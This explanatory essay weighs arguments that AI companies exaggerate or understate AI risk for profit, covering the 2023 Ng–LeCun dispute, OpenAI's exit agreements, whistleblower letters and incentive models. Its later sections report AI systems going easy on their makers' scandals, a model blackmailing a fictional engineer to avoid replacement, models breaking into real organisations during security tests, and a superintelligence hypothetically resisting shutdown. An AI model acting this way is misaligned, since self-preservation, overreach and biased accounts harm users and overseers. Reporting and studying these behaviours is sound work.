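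Recorded motives are also a biased sample, because people look harder for a motive after a warning has failed. Suppose 100 warnings prove true and 100 prove false, and 60 per cent of the speakers in each group had a stake. If investigators look into 80 per cent of the false warnings and 20 per cent of the true ones, they will find stakes behind 48 false warnings and 12 true ones. Eighty per cent of warnings from speakers with a stake will then appear to be false, even though having a stake had no effect on whether a warning was true.

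Successful warnings are also easy to mistake for false ones, because when people act on a warning and prevent the harm, only the effort and expense are visible afterwards. Supporters of the year 2000 repairs can always say that this is what happened. Such claims are sometimes right, so anyone judging past warnings fairly can't automatically accept or dismiss them.

*Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023) compares regulators' mistakes to the errors of a diagnostic test. To judge a test, doctors need its results for healthy people as well as sick ones. Scorers would likewise need cases where the danger was imaginary as well as those where it was real.

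1. Researchers choose the warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every warning about a product in certain newspapers in a given year. They collect reassurances in the same way.
2. They write down each claim with its date, the size of the predicted harm and what it assumes people will do. "Unrepaired payroll systems will miscalculate pensions in 2000" and "civilisation will end" are separate entries.
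3. One team records each speaker's interests from documents that predate the outcome, including interests that favoured saying the opposite. Its members don't know what happened.
4. A second team, which doesn't know who made the claim, judges how far it came true. Its members use a scale rather than a simple yes or no, because, as National Academies point out about chemicals and cancer, dangers usually come in degrees.
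5. Where people acted on the warning, the second team looks for places that did less, as Quiggin did with Italy. If there are none, it marks the claim as unresolved.

The researchers could then calculate separate likelihood ratios for speakers with and without a stake. If one group's warnings proved false 30 per cent of the time and the other's 50 per cent, the researchers would need about 93 resolved warnings from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hansen and Tickner's list contains only 32 cases that they classed as either real risks or false positives.

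Researchers could start such a list for AI now, recording each speaker's shares, salary and funding before anyone knows the outcome. It could include narrow claims, such as a warning that criminals will use a particular model to break into hospital networks within a year.

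## The 2023 charge that AI companies promote extinction fears for profit

In the last week of October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun publicly accused large companies of spreading the fear of human extinction to protect their business. Their fellow researchers Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that May, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed the charge.

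Much of the dispute concerned open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, released its Llama models this way, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their best models on their own computers and sold access to them. A law requiring a licence for large models could therefore hurt Meta and many small developers more than it hurt the other three companies.

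### What each of them said

Ng set out his view on 25 October in The Batch (2023), the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. They described someone using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system wiping people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he couldn't prove AI would not cause extinction, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not bring aliens here to destroy us.

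He thought many of the worriers were sincere but others stood to gain, including individuals who earn speaking fees, nonprofits that raise funds and legislators who attract campaign contributions. He added that lobbyists for some large companies wanted governments to license large models, which would hold back open source.

A few days later, he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some AI companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though he supported "thoughtful regulation".

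Reporters disagreed about how serious the accusation was. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) used the word "lying" in the summary beneath its milder headline. Ng's quoted words come close to an accusation of lying, since a company that creates a fear to avoid competition presumably doesn't share it. But he named nobody and did not say what any executive believed.

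In a post on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting **regulatory capture**, which means getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He told Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher who had warned of extinction, that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he called the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and said that objectives and guardrails could keep AI under control. He feared a different catastrophe, in which a few companies would control AI.

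He was inconsistent about whether the executives meant what they said. VentureBeat quotes him as writing that at least one big company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then added that he hadn't used the word "lying", and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. By saying they were worried, he gave up the charge of insincerity, at least for those leaders.

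Hinton replied to both men. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy", and that this did not fit his own case, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is some evidence that he was sincere, although he was retiring and may have given up less than a younger researcher would have. It doesn't refute Ng, because companies can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. LeCun made that point in his answer, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business.

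Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. This is weak evidence, because a company that was seeking it would also have denied it. In the interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*, he described three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by people who repurpose the technology, and the longer-term problem of controlling AI as capable as humans. He wanted to start discussing regulation well before such systems arrived, but gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

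In these exchanges, Ng's complaint about vagueness gives a reader the most to check. The standard account of how AI might escape control is more specific than "it could happen", since it makes claims about badly specified goals and systems that resist correction. But it doesn't give a probability, and Ng could fairly ask for better evidence that its steps will occur.

Ng had commercial interests too. He wrote in his letter that talk of extinction was frightening high-school students on courses designed by Kira Learning, a company backed by his investment firm, AI Fund. He ended the letter by advertising a new DeepLearning.AI course. A reader might want independent evidence that students were frightened, but she can read the accounts of extinction and judge for herself whether they are vague.

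### From profit to falsehood in seven steps

Ng and LeCun both gave reasons for doubting the danger that were separate from the profit motive, and neither claimed that the danger was unreal merely because companies profit from fear of it. But people who repeat the charge often treat the profit as a refutation, which requires something like the following argument.

| Step | Support | Conclusion it reaches |
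|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing rules would help large AI companies by burdening smaller firms and open-source developers. | Good for some rules, poor for others | The policy would benefit the speaker |
| 2. Fear of extinction makes governments more willing to adopt such rules. | Plausible, but the record is mixed | None by itself |
| 3. The leaders of these companies therefore gain from the fear. | Follows only if the fear doesn't cost them more in lost customers and unwelcome laws | The speaker benefits from the claim |
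| 4. They have warned the public about extinction. | Good | None by itself |
| 5. They do so because they gain, and do not believe it. | Weak | The speaker is insincere |
| 6. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence. | Fair, even if step 5 is false | The speaker's word is weak evidence |
| 7. AI will therefore not cause human extinction. | None | The claim is false |

California illustrates the mixed record on step 2. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and argued that it overlooked smaller models that could be just as disruptive.

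Step 4 is documented. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement on "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", along with about 375 researchers, academics and business leaders, by SiliconANGLE's count. But a signature doesn't show what the signer believed, and there is some evidence against step 5. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may already have been thinking about a company, but he had no AI models to sell.

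Step 6 can hold even if step 5 fails, because a sincere executive's interests may still have shaped his judgement. But it applies only to people with a stake. A reader who sets aside every AI company employee who signed the May statement still has the academics and other outsiders to consider. She shouldn't count each of them as separate evidence, though, since many may have learned the argument from the same few writers.

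The last step fails even if the other six hold. A reader who decides that Altman's warning is worthless as evidence should return to the chance of extinction she assigned before hearing it, not to zero.

LeCun later attacked the opposite inference, from danger to policy. Muffett's *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reproduces a numbered post in which LeCun mocks "The Doomer's Delusion". As LeCun presents it, the doomer starts from the claim that AI is likely to kill us all and concludes that we need monopoly control by a few regulated companies, remote kill switches, permanent liability for model builders and a ban on open source. Someone could reject all these policies and still accept the initial claim.

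### Suspecting the rules instead of the risk

The first two steps are enough to support a more defensible argument, that legislators should take extra care in examining rules that would benefit the companies asking for them. In their October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argued that the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would probably protect leading companies from start-ups. They also wrote that people shouldn't dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand. Their suspicion of the rules would be justified whether or not AI could cause extinction, much as legislators could accept the science of ozone loss and still distrust DuPont's advice on substitutes.

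How much a rule favours large companies depends on its design. Suppose a licence costs $5 million for each model. The fee adds 1 per cent to the costs of a company that spends $500 million on a model, but doubles the costs of a start-up that spends $5 million. If the law exempts models that cost less than $100 million, only the large company pays the fee. Elon Musk made a similar point when he replied to Ng that giant computer clusters costing billions are the danger, "not some startup in a garage".

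Other rules would penalise companies for releasing their models openly, whatever their size. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but Meta can't recall the copies of Llama that people have downloaded. A law that required a remote kill switch, or made developers liable for whatever others did with their models, would therefore favour OpenAI over Meta, even though Meta is one of the richest companies in the world.

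Some of the people LeCun accused of helping the large companies were proposing a measure that would cost those companies a great deal. VentureBeat reports that Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts had just called for companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A company with a $3 billion budget would have to spend $1 billion on safety, and a start-up with $3 million would have to spend $1 million. A lobbyist for a large company seems unlikely to have suggested this.

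A rule may also be worth having even though it helps the company that proposes it. DeepMind would gain from limits on open models, but those limits might reduce the misuse that Hassabis described, because a developer can't take back a model that a criminal has downloaded. The Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social media practices, told Fortune (2023) that releasing such models without guardrails was "completely irresponsible". Legislators who distrusted DeepMind could have asked the Center for its reasons.

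Hinton was blunter in a retort to LeCun that gave Benzinga its headline, *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. The comparison holds only if open models could do damage on that scale, which the two men disagreed about.

### Who warns, when they began and who objects

Company profits don't easily explain why people without a company to protect also fear extinction from AI. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio was an academic. The critics' best answer is that such people help the companies unintentionally. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that they "could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, similarly described the fear as a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies use to promote their products. This answer may be right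 about who benefits, but it implies that the believers are sincere, so their warnings can't be dismissed as a sales tactic.

Ng's list of incentives also covers people outside the companies who warn of extinction, since they need money and attention too. Bengio later launched a nonprofit, LawZero, with $30 million in funding to build safer AI, according to Fortune (2025). That is a reason to look for other people who share his estimate of the risk, but it has no bearing on his argument that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, which anyone can judge for themselves.

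The fear is also older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve their own intelligence, and in 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Critics can fairly reply that companies can promote an idea they didn't invent. Ng's complaint was about publicity, and in The Batch's *AI Jobs Proliferate, Big Compute Giveaway, Generated Video Upgrade* he dated the campaign by large businesses to 2023. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and its success would have brought the old idea to public attention even if no company had promoted it.

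Finally, many opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Fortune described Meta and IBM on one side and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on the other, each asking for different rules. The Decoder suggested that Meta might hope to make its models a standard that others build on, as Google did with Android, and earn money from extra services. Cédric O, a former French minister, had joined the French AI company Mistral, and Marcus wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation. If profiting from a claim made it false, Meta's and OpenAI's interests would together show that AI is both dangerous and safe.

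The critics' best answer is that LeCun gave reasons for his views, whoever employed him. The Decoder defended him by arguing that such a respected researcher could choose where to work, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. He still called fears about AI overblown in a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). But The Decoder's argument also applies to Hassabis, who could have chosen to work elsewhere too.

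Ng continued to distinguish between sincere believers and people with something to gain. In a 2024 letter in The Batch, he again listed incentives for spreading fear, beginning with companies that wanted governments to burden their competitors. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected people who were sincerely concerned about extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. By 2026 he was again listing what companies gain from fear.

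### AlgorithmWatch's version in 2026

In April 2026 Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argued that AI companies had found a new way to avoid regulation. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry played down its risks. AI companies, he wrote, draw attention to possible future disasters, which makes present harms look small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control their inventions.

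Companies still use the older method of questioning the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril himself mentions a lawsuit, heard the month before, over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products. The companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind, so it can question the evidence of present harm in court while DeepMind warns about the future.

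His main evidence is a change in what officials worried about. He writes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the May statement on extinction. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

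That sequence is consistent with Kayser-Bril's account, but ChatGPT was released in the middle of it. He also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, but they signed it, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it. Many of the signatories had no company to protect, and von der Leyen could have taken the warning seriously because of them.

Kayser-Bril also points to a March 2023 open letter in which Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them stopped work afterwards, so he suspects that the letter had some other purpose. But an executive who believes that everyone should stop may still refuse to stop alone, because his rivals would overtake him. The failure of the moratorium is good evidence that executives put competition ahead of caution, but much weaker evidence about whether they thought the danger was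 real.

His remaining precedent is the hyperloop, a proposed transport system that he says Musk promoted in 2013 to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. If so, Musk was willing to use a plan that was far from being realized to defeat a current policy. That is a reason to be wary of Musk, but it isn't evidence about Amodei or Hassabis.

Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met in secret to agree on this strategy. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the extinction story worked and kept using it. This is more plausible than a plot, but it is still a claim about intentions, and he cites no internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies.

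Kayser-Bril also differs from Ng on what the companies wanted. Ng thought fear would bring in strict licensing, which large companies would welcome, while Kayser-Bril thinks it helped them escape strict laws. Both could be right if companies were happy to accept a licence later in exchange for weaker rules now, and Schneier and Sanders noted in 2023 that American companies were asking Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from its tightest rules. But a critic who accepts both accounts can explain anything a company does, by treating support for a law as an attempt to hold back rivals and opposition as an attempt to avoid regulation. To make the theory testable, critics would have to say in advance which rules a company will support and which it will resist.

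### What the 2025 review made of such objections

Swoboda and colleagues had examined much of Kayser-Bril's case more than a year earlier, as the "Distraction Argument". They doubted that extinction talk brought in the investment, and questioned whether it explains why technology executives have so much influence over policy. They point out that executives dominate policy debates in many fields and usually play risks down. Deliberately frightening people would also be a risky strategy, since a frightened public is likely to demand more regulation of AI companies.

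They found little sign that present harms had been forgotten. In 2024 Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They cited a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They concluded that the claims of distraction were "largely unsupported", while allowing that some distraction was possible. The two aims can compete for money, for example, because removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

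The evidence about attention is weaker than Swoboda and six co-authors suggest. If interest in AI ethics rose by 20 per cent but would have risen by 50 per cent without the talk of extinction, then that talk caused a good deal of distraction despite the rise. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but they may also want to look for evidence of distraction that it left out.

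Swoboda and colleagues also review two popular arguments about the danger itself. One is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we should concentrate on those. They reply that we may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

The other argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could refuse to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, or switch it off. Schneier and Sanders cite a related claim by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the dangers won't arrive suddenly and we will have time to change course. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at almost everything) once it existed. It could copy itself to other computers, break into networks or manipulate the people trying to shut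 it down. They think refusing to build it is more promising, but this would require people to recognise the danger in advance and competing companies to agree to hold back.

Part of their reply depends on the definition, since a system far better than people at almost everything will probably also be better at avoiding shutdown. A skeptic can still deny that anyone will build such a system, or argue that weaker systems will give enough warning. If either argument succeeded, it would count against the extinction claim regardless of what Altman or LeCun stood to gain.

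## The charge that AI companies understate catastrophic risk

Safety advocates also argue from motive. They discount what a company says about the safety of its models because it loses money if governments restrict those models. Some go further and treat every reassurance as a sign of danger, which is the genetic fallacy again. More careful advocates claim only that a company's assurances are weak evidence and that the public can't learn much from its silence.

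### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that its exit papers should not have contained a provision for doing so. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." According to Business Insider, leaked documents that Vox then published showed that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers giving the company that handles OpenAI's equity sweeping power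 over former employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says this suggests that he did know. But executives sign long legal documents they haven't read, so the signature shows only that he could have known.

OpenAI reversed course on 23 May. In a memo seen by CNBC, it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the ban, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the change released a majority of former staff.

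The threat mattered even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and five people who would know about it leave. If each would independently have a 50 per cent chance of speaking up about a real problem, and none would invent one, their silence should lower her estimate to less than 1 per cent. If a threat in their exit agreements cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 5 per cent, their silence should lower her estimate only to 16 per cent.

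### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after the memo, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how adequate their protections are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else.

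Confidentiality agreements protect a company's secrets rather than its reputation, but they still stopped staff from giving the public the missing information about AI risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they focus on illegal activity and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. They would not ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding pay or shares that staff had already earned.
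2. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The letter bases its claims of danger, including possible human extinction, on governments, outside experts and the companies' own statements, rather than on the companies' financial incentives. One can consistently quote companies one distrusts if their admissions go against their own interests.

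The signatories had interests too, since the first commitment would protect their own shares. But former employees who held OpenAI shares also stood to lose money if the letter frightened investors. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, has said that he refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity, which suggests he was sincere. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which fits their stated fear of retaliation but prevents readers from checking what they knew.

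Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) describes a complaint to the US financial regulator alleging that OpenAI had made staff waive their federal rights. On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether the company had removed the restrictions and how often staff had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. He also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of the GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. That claim is still supported only by what employees told the newspaper.

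### Bengio on costs that fall on others

Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed the letter, has made the best-known economic version of the charge. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replies to people who want to speed up AI research so that its benefits arrive sooner. He observes that many of these arguments come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a stake in short-term profits. To them, the risks of AI are an **externality**, a cost that falls on others.

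Suppose a company expects $10 billion in profit from a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the profit. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion and it gains by releasing the model.

This company could publish the 1 in 1,000 figure and release the model anyway. The externality explains why it would take too much risk, not why it would understate that risk. It has a reason to understate the risk only if an honest figure would drive away customers or lead a government to step in. Advocates often mistake evidence of recklessness for evidence of concealment.

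Extinction also differs from most externalities because the executives would die too. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, but perhaps not strong enough. People often accept small risks to their own lives for money, and an executive who stands to gain billions might accept a risk of extinction that the public would refuse.

Bengio compares AI companies with fossil fuel companies and with the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, already existed at the time, though he describes the case as predating it. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug. The corrected example still supports Bengio's call for outside regulation, perhaps more strongly than his version does.

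He discusses motives, but his main argument is that nobody has a method for ensuring that an AI system more intelligent than humans behaves as its developers intend, and that the benefits of building one sooner don't justify the risk. Someone who thinks he is unfair to the lobbyists still has to answer that argument.

### Pressures inside a company

Several pressures could lead a company to understate danger, and most of them don't require anyone to lie.

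Competition for customers is one reason an AI company might understate risk. A company earns nothing from a model during testing, and a rival may launch first, so the company has a reason to test less. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 conversations. A test of 500 conversations has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, compared with less than 1 per cent for a test of 5,000. A company that ran the shorter test and missed the fault could truthfully report that it had found none.

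Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that competition may discourage safety research because rivals can often use the results without paying for them. The companies also share a reputation, so a serious AI accident would hurt all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole nuclear industry. A company whose carelessness caused such an accident would bear only part of the loss.

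The law gives companies a reason to disclose hazards, because courts can punish them for failing to warn about hazards they knew of. But it also gives them a reason not to investigate hazards or write them down, because an internal memo describing a hazard can become evidence against the company. For the largest disasters the law may have little effect, because the damages would exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a company **judgment-proof**.

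Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends a law that would require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. He discloses his job and says his employer did not fund the research. His interest is a reason to scrutinize the recommendation, but readers can check the point about judgment-proof companies by comparing a company's assets with the damage it could do.

Employees who own shares have a personal stake in the company's success. An engineer with $3 million in shares may lose a third of their value if her warning frightens investors, which gives her a reason to stay quiet even without an exit agreement.

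Staff opinion can also shift because people leave. If 30 of 100 employees are seriously worried and 15 of those 30 leave, the worried share falls to about 18 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on the long-term control of AI, left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". CNBC reports that OpenAI, which had promised the team a fifth of its computing power over four years, disbanded it a year after creating it.

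Wishful thinking affects people who stay at AI companies. Bengio notes that when the future is so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Trout lists overconfident founders among the industry's distortions, along with a statistical effect that arises even when people are unbiased. If ten companies each make an honest but imperfect estimate of a model's danger, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release first, and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the risk.

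Finally, companies usually learn about a model's failures first and decide whether, when and how to disclose them. Because outsiders may have no other source, any of the other pressures can lead to a public understatement of risk.

### What a market model says about safety spending

Competition and customers can also reward safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out how much safety a market would pay for when one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation.

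In the model, the AI company first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, the agencies decide whether to add safety training of their own, and they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, b is how much accidents add to its costs, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The remaining costs are a. The total training is

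N = k + n^ρ

where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the AI company's. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the AI company's general data counts for less than data about travel bookings.

An agency adds data until the next item costs as much as it saves, so it aims for

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. With β = 1 and bA/λ = 10,000, it aims for 100. If the AI company's work contributes 40, the agency adds 60. If it contributes 70, the agency adds only 30. If it contributes 120, the agency adds nothing and enjoys more safety than it would have bought.

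The AI company earns money from this work through higher fees, but the agencies keep some of the benefit. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and both sides have equal bargaining power, the AI company gets half of the benefit. If ρ = 0.5 and the agencies are also training the chatbot themselves, the company then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise everyone's combined profit.

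The agencies each tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because a safer chatbot helps them take customers from one another. Competition can still reduce total safety spending, since it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect. Fines for accidents raise safety spending, but very strict rules could drive the AI company out of the market.

These results support part of the safety advocates' case, that the company training the model may spend too little on safety. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In his model, safety is profitable because travel agencies bear the cost of accidents. No agency would cover the cost of a pandemic, so that incentive would be much weaker for catastrophic risks.

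The model also assumes similar agencies, a single AI company and a technology that doesn't let one agency drive out the rest. Nobody in it misleads anyone, because the agencies know how much safety work the company has done before they agree on a fee. If they had to rely on the company's own account, it could charge for safety work it hadn't done. The model therefore provides no direct evidence about whether companies understate danger.

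### Lobbying, promises and late notice

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about how the industry influences governments. Most worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas critics in the 2023 dispute had mostly accused large companies of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors. The experts gave the example of attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, in which companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power so that fewer models would count as advanced.

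The 17 interviews included nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the industry's own account is missing. Most of the experts didn't think the industry had already captured American policy. Wei and colleagues point out that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture to serve their own interests, so the accusation needs checking too.

AI companies disagreed over SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's sponsor, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. After legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A commercial interest in avoiding rules can't fully explain this disagreement, since the two companies sell similar products and the bill would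 have covered both.

A company can oppose a bill and still believe the danger is real. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and he could believe it while thinking that California had written a bad law. Lobbyists would be understating the danger if they told legislators that a risk was remote while the company's researchers were telling its board that it was serious. Critics would need the companies' internal papers to show that.

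In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been evidence that the company took the risk seriously, because keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors. Anyone who trusted Anthropic more because of it should now trust it less. But the company changed its policy publicly, and the change doesn't show that it thinks the danger is smaller, just as the executives' failure to stop work after the 2023 moratorium letter didn't show that they thought so.

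OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is closer to understatement. Until a company reports a breach, everyone else acts on an estimate of the danger that the company knows may be too low. Delays can be innocent, because investigators need time to work out what happened. One way to judge a delay is to compare how quickly the company announces good and bad news. If it publishes a record test score within a day but takes six weeks to confirm a breach, it is demanding more proof for the bad news.

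### Chatbots that go easy on their makers

People increasingly learn about AI companies from those companies' own products. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down scandals involving their makers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and chose 21 models, three from each of seven companies.

The researchers collected 206 negative stories about these companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and from links popular on Hacker News, a technology forum. They used 25 kinds of prompt to question the models about the stories, asking, for example, whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models, which were not told which model had written each answer, scored the answers for language, content and completeness.

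Finke and Casper measured how much more lenient a company's models were toward that company, adjusting for the fact that some chatbots are more lenient toward every company and some scandals are worse than others. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more lenient, xAI's models average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models average 0.40 and 0.45. xAI's models are 0.10 more lenient toward xAI than toward other companies, and the other models are 0.05 less lenient, so the extra leniency is 0.15.

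| Company | Extra kindness to itself (−1 to 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. For OpenAI, the effect is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. No user would notice that in a single conversation, but it could add up over hundreds of millions of conversations.

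The study can't show whether anyone intended this. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or might do so by accident, for instance by including flattering internal documents in the training data. A model might also develop the habit by itself. One possible cause is that Anthropic, in its published guidelines, asks Claude to be cautious about actions of its own that could harm the company's reputation, though it also asks Claude to be even-handed.

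At each of the four companies whose models favoured their makers, the newest model was the least biased. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behaving well. The difference could also be due to chance.

Many of the stories had nothing to do with catastrophe, such as one about a customer who waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. The study is therefore evidence that some products favour their makers, but only indirect evidence about how companies describe the risk of extinction. Researchers could repeat it with reports of failed safety tests. Anyone who asks a chatbot about its maker's safety record should also ask a rival's chatbot. Specialists may need this advice too, since Trout used Claude for research and early drafting on an article about companies like Anthropic.

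### Companies that publish bad news about themselves

Companies also publish findings that make them look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a **system card**, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. One test gave the model fictional evidence that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail him in 84 per cent of trials. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In September, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model a "Critical" rating for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety rules.

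The companies that published these announcements do not always conceal danger. But each announcement also shows that the model is powerful, so publishing it may not have been against the company's interest.

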